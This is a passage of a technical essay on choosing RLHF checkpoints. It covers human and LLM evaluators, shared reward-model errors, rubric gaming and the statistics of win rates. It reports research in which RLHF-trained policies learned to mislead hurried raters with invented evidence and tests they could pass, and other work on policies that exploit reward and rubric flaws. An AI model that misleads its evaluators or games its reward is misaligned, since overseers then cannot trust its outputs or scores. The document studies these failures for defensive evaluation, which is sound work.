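|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first setting, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

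Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, and evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so a few careless people can't explain the increase. The evaluators' comments explain it better. The original model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. The trained model's wrong programs could also pass every test an evaluator wrote.

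A panel that chose the checkpoint with more approved answers would have picked the trained model each time. That would have done little harm here, because the two versions were about equally correct. But the panel's bias had shifted by roughly 6 to 14 points in favour of the trained model, and a shift that large could hide a real drop in correctness of several points.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* that bugs in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. In the question-answering runs, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. Training could therefore teach the policy to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

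Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they truncated the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

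The original researchers defend the design in a reply published with the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that cutting inputs short is common in reinforcement learning software.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It doesn't show that the raters were reliable, because the critics didn't repeat the human study. Higher accuracy also doesn't settle whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. The programming result seems more reliable, because the code cut off only about 30% of those prompts, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect there. For checkpoint selection, the experiment is still good evidence that a hurried panel can favour a policy that has learned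 to persuade, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

An answer can persuade raters without invented evidence. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues on raters who approve flawed answers because the answers are assertive, and Sharma and colleagues on raters who approve sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. Wen and colleagues also point out that the human study by Sharma and colleagues used a model instructed to deceive people, so it shows what can sway raters but not that normal training produces such behavior.

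Length may sway raters too. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, and other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, but 76.4% when the edit made the summary shorter. Their larger reward model's preference for the edited version fell further, from 82.8% to 62.6%. Some of the shortening edits may have been less valuable, but the figures suggest that people also favor longer summaries, though less strongly than the reward model does.

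### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Adding raters reduces noise, but it can make a shared bias worse. Suppose 41.0% of raters approve a typical wrong answer before RLHF and 65.1% do so afterwards. If three raters decide independently, the chance that a majority approves the answer is 37% before and 72% after, so the gap grows from 24 percentage points to 35. Removing unusual raters doesn't help much. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

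Giving raters complete prompts has somewhat better support. In the physicians' data, missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing them would leave most of the disagreement.

Raters agree more often after discussion, but that agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than independent agreement. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they discussed. Some probably noticed errors they had missed, and others may have deferred to a colleague. A developer who uses discussion should record each rater's first answer separately.

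Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two other forms of help in *Confirmation bias*. In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, with help from a language model. They knew the model was usually right, and its initial answer was correct on three of the four questions. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both possible answers.

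People who read both sides did better when the model was wrong and moved less towards its answer. But their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher (73% versus 69% for the others), and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. The model alone scored 75%. A bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

Pairwise rating may protect the panel a little from being misled, because raters see the arguments for both answers when two checkpoints disagree. It doesn't help when both checkpoints make the same mistake, and checkpoints from the same run probably often do.

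In the second study, participants checked a model's long answers by researching them online, and became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong. Structured research guidance from the model did not help overall. Search tools alone are therefore not a reliable way to prevent rating errors, perhaps because people look for confirmation of the answer they have just read.

Expertise should help when raters know something that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment on people working with a language model, which had more optimistic results, and concluded that such knowledge probably explained part of the experiment's success. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve. Experts also need time to use what they know. Readers with no time limit supplied the correct answers for the question-answering task in which hurried evaluators were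 misled, but they had judged the questions, not the model's arguments. Extra time is therefore a sensible precaution, though the experiment didn't test whether it would have protected raters from the trained policy.

A reference answer might work like a concrete criterion, by giving the rater something definite to check. The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* shows how consistent such checking can be, but it doesn't show that raters with a reference answer would resist a persuasive argument for a different one.

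### When does a panel count as gold?

A small panel's reliability depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the goal is a tone that users enjoy, the preferences of representative users are the target. If the goal includes correctness, the panel's ratings are a gold standard only when its members can verify the answers and judge every checkpoint's mistakes equally strictly. A panel comes close to meeting both conditions when it rates short summaries of short posts, but not when it rates long technical answers under a three-minute limit, where its approval is another proxy for quality.

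A developer can test for this bias by adding questions with known answers to the evaluation. The developer then compares how often the panel approves each checkpoint's answers to the questions that both checkpoints got wrong. If the panel approves the later checkpoint's wrong answers more often, that checkpoint's win rate is probably inflated. For open-ended prompts, the developer can give a sample of the same pairs to experts with no time limit and see whether they prefer a different checkpoint.

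## When do evaluators share the training reward's mistakes?

An evaluator is likely to share the training reward's mistakes if both learned from the same labels, started from the same pretrained model or apply the same written criteria. Training steers the policy towards responses that the training reward overrates. If the evaluator overrates them too, the scores it gives keep rising after true quality has peaked, and it picks a checkpoint from too late in training. The evaluator's accuracy on ordinary text matters less than whether it makes mistakes on the same responses as the training reward.

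### A less accurate evaluator can be the better check

Suppose the training reward scores the worse response higher on 30% of test pairs. Evaluator A errs on 20% of pairs, but three quarters of its errors are on pairs that the training reward also misranks. Evaluator B errs on 25% of pairs, independently of the training reward. On the pairs that the training reward misranks, A is right 50% of the time and B is right 75% of the time.

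Now suppose the policy learns to write the kind of response that the training reward overrates, so that pairs containing such responses make up 60% of the total. If each evaluator's accuracy on each kind of pair stays the same, A's overall accuracy falls from 80% to 67%, while B's stays at 75%. A's additional errors also tend to favour later checkpoints, because those checkpoints produce more of the overrated responses.

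Some errors in the training reward do little damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a reward error can slow the improvement in true reward, leave it almost unchanged or speed it up. In the simulations in *Chasing the Tail*, a reward that ranked the best responses correctly was enough to guide training, even if it was wrong about poor ones. An evaluator therefore needs to be independent of the training reward mainly on responses that the training reward scores highly.

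Adding more evaluators doesn't remove an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging helps. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as precise as the mean of this many independent judges:

J_effective = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no number is worth more than two.

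Agreement between judges can't show that they are right. Afrin and Shihab point out that if we assume a response's quality is higher by some amount and every judge's error is lower by the same amount, the judges' scores don't change. The scores therefore can't distinguish a good response from a bad one that every judge overrates. That takes outside evidence, such as human labels or answers that can be checked.

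### Five things evaluators can share

| Shared with the training reward | Error that can survive | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The policy does well only on familiar prompts | Use new prompts |
| Preference labels | Both models learn the same labelling mistakes | Use labels from other raters |
| Pretraining | Both models start with the same tendencies | Start from another pretrained model |
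| Model family | Both models have similar knowledge and style preferences | Use another developer's model |
| Written specification of quality | Both models ignore what the instructions leave out | Rewrite the instructions or remove the rubric |

Strictly, two models share pretraining when they start from the same pretrained weights. Models from one family may have separate weights, but their developer probably trained them on overlapping data with similar methods. Changing the raters removes individual labelling mistakes but not preferences most people have, such as a liking for confident answers.

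An evaluator that resembles the policy may overrate every checkpoint by about the same amount, which doesn't affect the choice between them. But if it resembles the training reward, its bias is likely to grow as the policy learns to exploit that reward. Most research on related models covers resemblance to the policy or doesn't separate the two kinds.

### Reward models with the same labels or pretraining

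In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of pretraining from that of reward-model training. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained each version as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

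The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed much more about optimised responses. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models with the same pretraining scored its choice higher than models with different pretraining did. This gap was still there in larger models. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

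Eisenstein and colleagues also ran RLHF on the summarisation task and sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps. The average rank correlation between reward models fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The correlation was lower between reward models with different pretraining than between those with the same pretraining.

A held-out reward model with the same pretraining as the training reward is likely to score the policy too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues object that Anthropic's train and test reward models shared their pretraining, so comparing them may have understated overoptimization.

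Reward models pretrained with different seeds still shared some errors. Policies trained against ensembles of five such models wrote summaries that were too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too wordy when it measured summary quality. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. All the models in an ensemble made similar errors, probably because they were trained on the same data.

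These experiments used models that are small and old by current standards, but newer work also finds that pretraining shapes a reward model's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In an earlier test of two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one "Love". The difference also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with identical data and settings.

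One-word answers differ greatly from the responses that RLHF policies write. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested what policies learn from reward models in different families by training small Qwen and Llama policies against a Qwen or a Llama reward model. Both reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons and were about 80% accurate on held-out pairs.

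The researchers then asked the trained policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and asked them 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model | Made up details about invented things (%) | Left factual questions unanswered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | 83 | 10 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97 | 10 |
| Qwen | Llama | 17 | 67 |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 95 | 21 |
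| Llama | Qwen | 100 | 10 |
| Llama | Llama | 30 | 98 |

Policies trained against the Qwen reward model learned to make up details, while those trained against the Llama reward model learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The two reward models had quite different weaknesses even though their accuracy was similar and their data came from the same source. Model family may not be the only reason, because the researchers also trained the Qwen reward model on fewer comparisons, since it needed fewer to reach the same accuracy.

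On the Qwen starting model's responses, the Llama reward model gave made-up details no higher scores than honest uncertainty, so it probably would not have rewarded a run for making up more of them. This is encouraging for choosing checkpoints with a reward model from another family. But neither reward model gave noticeably lower scores to answers that adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, although gold reward models scored them much lower, so changing the family would not reveal that error. The tendency to follow mistaken suggestions hardly grew during training, apparently because neither reward model scored it higher.

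Wang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours policies from its own family. It scored their responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this advantage existed before training, and the policies did not exploit their own family's reward model any more easily. A constant advantage like this cancels out in checkpoint selection. Wang and colleagues did not test the more important case, a held-out evaluator from the same family as the training reward.

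### How alike are LLM judges' errors?

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so an LLM judge may share the training reward's mistakes even though, unlike a second reward model, it doesn't need the developer's preference labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

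Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy mattered more. In the first collection, sharing a company raised this agreement by about two points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. A developer who replaces one leading model with a leading model from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected.

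Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

For example, suppose a judge and a checkpoint are both wrong on the same 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions. The judge then accepts a wrong answer on 9% of all questions. If training against a related grader raises that agreement to 80%, the judge accepts wrong answers on 12%. The later checkpoint scores three points higher without answering any more questions correctly.

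Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of models more precisely. Their measure, called CAPA, compares the models' observed agreement with what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. As with Cohen's κ, 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each possible answer, not just its first choice.

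Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

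In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Both projects used questions with known answers, so their results are better evidence of shared factual errors than of shared tastes in writing. Neither project followed a policy through training. A judge related to the policy may do little harm if their similarity stays constant, but training the policy against a reward model related to the judge may make the policy more like the judge.

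A stronger judge can also make the same kinds of mistake as a weaker one, only less often. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made each type of error in almost the same proportion. The reference panel decided which credits were incorrect, so errors that the panel shared with both graders don't appear in these figures.

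### Judges related to the model that supplied the training data

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge's preferences can reach the policy through training. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate student models on each one's answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

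The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does with the judge related to its training data than with the other student's judge. If the related judge gives it a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%. The student's score is 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than that average. The published score is the average of the two students' scores.

For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

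| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges from a different series were older and weaker, so their low score may not mean that they were fairer. Random judging errors pull win rates towards 50%, which lowers the score. The results also varied between model families. When Li and colleagues compared students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero even though the judges were the models that had written the students' training data.

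RLHF usually trains a policy on a grader's judgments, not on text the grader has written. In the test closest to this setup, GPT-4o and Gemini chose between pairs of responses for DPO training, and the score fell to 5.2%. If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 5.2% means a win rate of 52.6% with the related judge and 47.4% with the other. That difference is large enough to reverse the order of two close checkpoints.

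The experiment compared fully trained student models, so it doesn't show how the bias develops during training. But when Li and colleagues mixed the synthetic training data with other data, the leakage score rose with the share of synthetic data, with no clear threshold. A policy might similarly pick up more of a grader's preferences the longer it trains, and a related judge would then favour later checkpoints. This is a good reason not to use the training grader, or a closely related model, as the only judge.

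Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their distinctive style but keep the content, the leakage score for the GPT–Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it recognises a response is a poor test of independence.

### Better graders with the same rubric

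A judge from a different model family can still apply the training reward's incomplete definition of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues had their reference panel of three frontier models compare the starting model with the checkpoint from the medical run that used GPT-OSS-120B, their stronger training grader. The panel preferred the trained checkpoint on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it.

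The same three models gave both verdicts, so the reversal came from the instructions. The rubric-free judges also rated five qualities on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change from starting model to trained checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to check correctness or the absence of something undesirable. After training, responses met 42.5% of the "contains" criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the other group, down from 51.6%. They also became longer and made more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence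 is correlational.

No humans compared the two models' responses, so we can't be sure the starting model was better. LLM judges usually favour longer responses, which makes their preference for the shorter ones more convincing. But the judges also had to rate conciseness, and that may have made them stricter about length.

The result changes how to read this run's HealthBench score, which was about ten points higher at the last checkpoint than at the start. HealthBench may be a less independent check than its physician-written criteria suggest, because about 76% of its weight also rewards responses for containing something. A late checkpoint could therefore score well on it for much the same reason as on the training rubric.

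Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no grader. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same responses with and without the rubric. A smaller difference means the policy has absorbed more of the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It avoids graders' errors, but it still measures progress towards the rubric. In the GPT-OSS-120B runs, it kept improving through the last checkpoint, even in medicine, where the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model.

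### New prompts with the same judge

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) hold out only the questions in *PRAGREST*, where they train language models to understand what people imply without saying it. The starting model writes the training questions and reference answers, and an unchanged copy of it judges whether the policy's answers are correct. To choose a checkpoint, they generate 600 new questions and grade every checkpoint with the same judge and pass mark. They describe this score as the training reward computed on held-out data.

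New questions can reveal overfitting but not whether the trained model has exploited the judge's errors. The same is true with a learned reward model. In a check before reinforcement learning, the judge agreed with people on 80 of 100 answers, so it had errors to exploit.

The risk may be modest for this task. The policy has to give short answers that match a reference, which leaves less room for padding or persuasion than open-ended responses do. The selected 8- and 14-billion-parameter models also gained more than five points on average across three separate benchmarks with known answers, but we don't know whether another checkpoint would have done better.

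The rule for ties is harder to defend. When two checkpoints score the same, Park and colleagues choose the later one, which they consider more conservative because it has absorbed more of the training signal. But the earlier checkpoint is safer if the policy is exploiting the judge's errors.

### Testing an evaluator's independence

Developers can test for shared mistakes by checking whether the evaluator and the training reward diverge late in training. They can have each checkpoint write several responses to the same prompts, rank the responses with both scorers and track the correlation between the rankings. A falling correlation suggests that the evaluator doesn't share all the errors that the policy is learning to exploit. Wang and colleagues saw a related sign when they measured how much higher a Qwen reward model scored responses than a Llama one did. They set a threshold that this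 gap exceeded for 5% of the starting model's responses, and during training the gap exceeded it for 8.2% of responses.

If the two scorers keep agreeing, the test is inconclusive. The policy may still be improving, or both scorers may be making the same mistake. To find out which, the developer needs labelled pairs, preferably of responses from late checkpoints that the training reward scores highly. The developer can then measure how often the evaluator is right on pairs that the training reward gets wrong. In the opening example, this was 50% for evaluator A and 75% for evaluator B, although A was more accurate overall.

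The κ formula can measure the overlap in two scorers' mistakes with a single number if they count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. A and the training reward agree in this sense on 80% of pairs, compared with 62% expected by chance, so κ is 0.47. The κ between B and the training reward is zero.

Wrong labels make evaluators appear to share more mistakes than they do. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong and both scorers are perfect. Both appear wrong on the same 15% of pairs, so κ is 1 even though neither has made an error. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for numerical scores and recommend two independent quality measures, ideally of different kinds, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. With human labels, a simple precaution is to use only pairs on which two raters independently agree.

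The developer can also change one part of the evaluator at a time and see whether it still picks the same checkpoint. Removing the rubric but keeping the judge shows whether the choice depends on the written specification, and using another company's model with the same rubric shows whether it depends on the model family. If either change moves the choice to a much earlier checkpoint, people should compare the two checkpoints directly. If the choice stays the same, all the models may still share an error, so the developer should check some of the chosen checkpoint's answers against known facts.

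## How many prompts and ratings does it take to tell two checkpoints apart?

An unbiased evaluator can still pick the wrong checkpoint if it sees too few prompts. About 190 comparisons are usually enough to detect a checkpoint that truly wins 60% of the time, but detecting one that wins 52% of the time takes about 4,900. Neighbouring checkpoints are often that close, so a small panel can't reliably identify the best one, though it can still pick one that is nearly as good.

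### The standard error of a win rate

Suppose raters compare checkpoints A and B on n prompts, with one rating per prompt and no ties. Each comparison scores 1 if B wins and 0 if A wins. If B's true win rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured win rate. With 100 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 points and the interval is about ±10 points. A measured win rate of 58% is then compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 48% to 68%.

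To plan a comparison, the developer needs the number of prompts that gives enough statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. A two-sided 5% test declares a difference when the measured win rate is more than 1.96 × 0.5/√n from 50%. For 80% power, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold:

p − 0.5 = [0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p))] / √n

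Solving for n gives

n = [0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges in medicine, reports a similar figure of about 114 comparisons to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power. For win rates near 50%, the formula for the number of comparisons simplifies to about 1.96/δ² for 80% power and 2.63/δ² for 90%, where δ is the distance from 50%. Halving δ quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

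*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the second version and suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In its example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies that 731 comparisons are needed. But the 95% interval on that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%. Only 62 comparisons would be needed if the true win rate were 70%, and no number would be enough if it were 50%. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision.

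### What goes wrong in small samples

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) shows that if 65% of people prefer system B, a sample of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, while a sample of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a significant result requires at least 18 of them, or 72%, to prefer the same system, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true preference by at least seven percentage points. Some significant results may even favour the other system.

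Card and colleagues also surveyed 117 human-rated comparisons in 41 language-processing papers from 2019. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer. With typical variation between raters, the most common design, three raters and 100 items, had adequate power to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Checks on RLHF runs can be just as small. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers rated 200 examples drawn from all the checkpoints of a run. Their win rates for the policy were 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the LLM judge's 68.5%. Each human figure has an interval of about ±6 points, which is narrow enough to check the judge's overall win rate. But if the examples came evenly from ten checkpoints, each checkpoint would have only 20 examples and an interval of about ±20 points.

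*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends using at least 500 prompts with an LLM judge and treats a win rate above 55% as a meaningful improvement. By the same formulas, a 5% test with 500 prompts has about 61% power to detect a true win rate of 55%. Roitman's rule is stricter than this test because it requires the measured win rate to exceed 55%, and a checkpoint with a true win rate of 55% will meet that requirement only half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a checkpoint needs a true win rate of about 57%.

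The rule does guard well against false alarms, since a checkpoint no better than its rival passes only about 1.3% of the time. With nine such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes could reach about 11%. A developer can reasonably use this rule to decide whether to replace a working checkpoint, but shouldn't treat a win rate of 53% as evidence that two checkpoints are equal.

### Rater error

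Rating mistakes that don't favour either checkpoint move the measured win rate towards 50%. If raters pick the better response 75% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%, and the required sample rises from 194 to 783. In general, if raters are right with probability r, the win rate's distance from 50% is multiplied by 2r − 1, and the required sample by about 1/(2r − 1)².

Developers rarely know r, but they can measure a, the share of comparisons on which two raters agree. The earlier formula for raters with independent errors gives (2r − 1)² = 2a − 1, so the sample grows by

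1 / (2a − 1)

This factor is 2.3 at the summarisation project's 72% agreement. It rises to 3.3 at 65%, the agreement rate for pairs of summaries from a single policy, and detecting a true win rate of 60% then takes about 650 ratings.

This correction applies when the true win rate means the share of prompts on which B's response really is better. If the developer wants to know what share of users would prefer B, disagreement between users is part of what they are measuring and needs no correction. Win rates measured with earlier panels already include rater error, so applying the correction to them would count that error twice.

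### Ties and pairing

Ties carry almost no information about which checkpoint is better. Lee discards them and describes the resulting sample sizes as a best case. If 41% of comparisons are ties, as in the assistant study described earlier, you need about 330 comparisons to get 194 decisive ones.

Counting each tie as half a win gives almost the same power as dropping ties, but the developer has to calculate the standard error from the actual scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, because ties make the scores less variable. In this example, a 60% win rate among decisive comparisons becomes 55.9% overall. Putting 55.9% into the formula for wins and losses would give a sample of about 560, which is much too large.

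When every checkpoint answers the same prompts, the developer can analyse the difference between two checkpoints' scores on each prompt, which removes most of the variation caused by prompt difficulty. If each checkpoint's scores have variance s² and the two checkpoints' scores have correlation ρ, the difference has variance 2s²(1 − ρ). If prompts account for 74% of the variance, as they did in Landesberg's judge scores, a paired analysis needs only about a quarter as many prompts as an unpaired one.

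Pairing also helps with pass/fail grades. Suppose checkpoint A passes 170 of 300 prompts and B passes 190. Treated as two separate samples, the difference of 6.7 points has an interval of roughly −1 to +15. But suppose the grades differ on only 60 prompts, and B passes on 40 of those. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard test for such data, uses only these prompts:

χ² = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

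This exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the same grades are now good evidence for B.

A direct comparison between two checkpoints is paired by design and is more efficient than comparing each with a reference model. If A wins 50% of the time against the reference and B wins 55%, telling them apart without pairing takes about 1,560 comparisons each, or 3,120 in total. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B would also win 55% of direct comparisons with A, and detecting that difference takes only 783 comparisons. A developer can use a reference model to produce a shortlist and then compare the finalists directly.

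### Ratings that are not independent

All these sample sizes assume that each comparison adds independent information. Several questions about one document, or several turns of one conversation, add less. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test was therefore as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

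Ratings are also grouped by rater. A rater who likes long answers may lean towards the same checkpoint in every choice. The formula for judges with correlated errors applies here too. If each rater gives m ratings and the correlation between one rater's choices is ρ, then n ratings are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

Suppose ρ is 0.05, so the long-run win rate varies between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Then 300 ratings from five raters give as much information as 76 independent ratings, while 300 from 30 raters give as much as 207. Five raters can never give more information than 100 independent ratings, however many responses they rate. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly proves that when a reward model is trained on a fixed number of raters, some error remains even with unlimited examples from each.

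In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used simulations based on real ratings to measure how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart. In one dataset, the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments. Distinguishing two simulated models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the batches were ignored and 2,500 when they were taken into account. Other measures needed two to five times as many ratings.

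A rater's strictness distorts the comparison less if the same person judges every checkpoint's response to a prompt. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found that this arrangement made rankings of translation systems more repeatable. It also recommends giving raters equal workloads, so that the fastest rater doesn't dominate the result.

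### More prompts or more ratings per prompt?

For a win rate, it is usually better to spend the budget on new prompts than on second opinions. If N prompts each get K ratings, the variance of the win rate is

(variance between prompts + variance between ratings of the same prompt / K) / N

More ratings per prompt reduce only the part divided by K, while more prompts reduce both. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time and the checkpoints are nearly equal. The variance between prompts is then 0.0625, and the variance between ratings of the same prompt is 0.1875. A budget of 300 ratings gives:

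| Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.2 |

Majority votes don't change this conclusion. With the same raters and a true win rate of 60%, taking the majority of three ratings per prompt requires about 410 prompts and 1,240 ratings for 80% power, while one rating per prompt requires 783 prompts and 783 ratings.

Riley and colleagues reached the same recommendation by simulating repeated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. For a fixed budget, one rating per item was best. They caution that other tasks may have different patterns of noise.

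Other work seems to recommend the opposite. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the reliable design with the fewest total ratings almost always had more than ten ratings per item, with at most 1,000 ratings in total. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found benefits from as many as 100 ratings per item.

The disagreement comes mostly from what these studies measure. They test how well a model's labels, such as whether a comment is toxic, match people's labels on the same items. Some of their measures compare the full spread of opinion on each item, which a single rating can't reveal. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of *Forest vs Tree*, recommends more items when the majority verdict matters and more raters when the range of opinion matters. A win rate is an average over prompts,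 so the developer doesn't need a precise verdict on any one prompt.

Scarce prompts are an exception. If specialists have to write each prompt, and a new prompt costs c times as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per prompt in this example is √(3c). When a prompt costs as much as three ratings, the best number is three.

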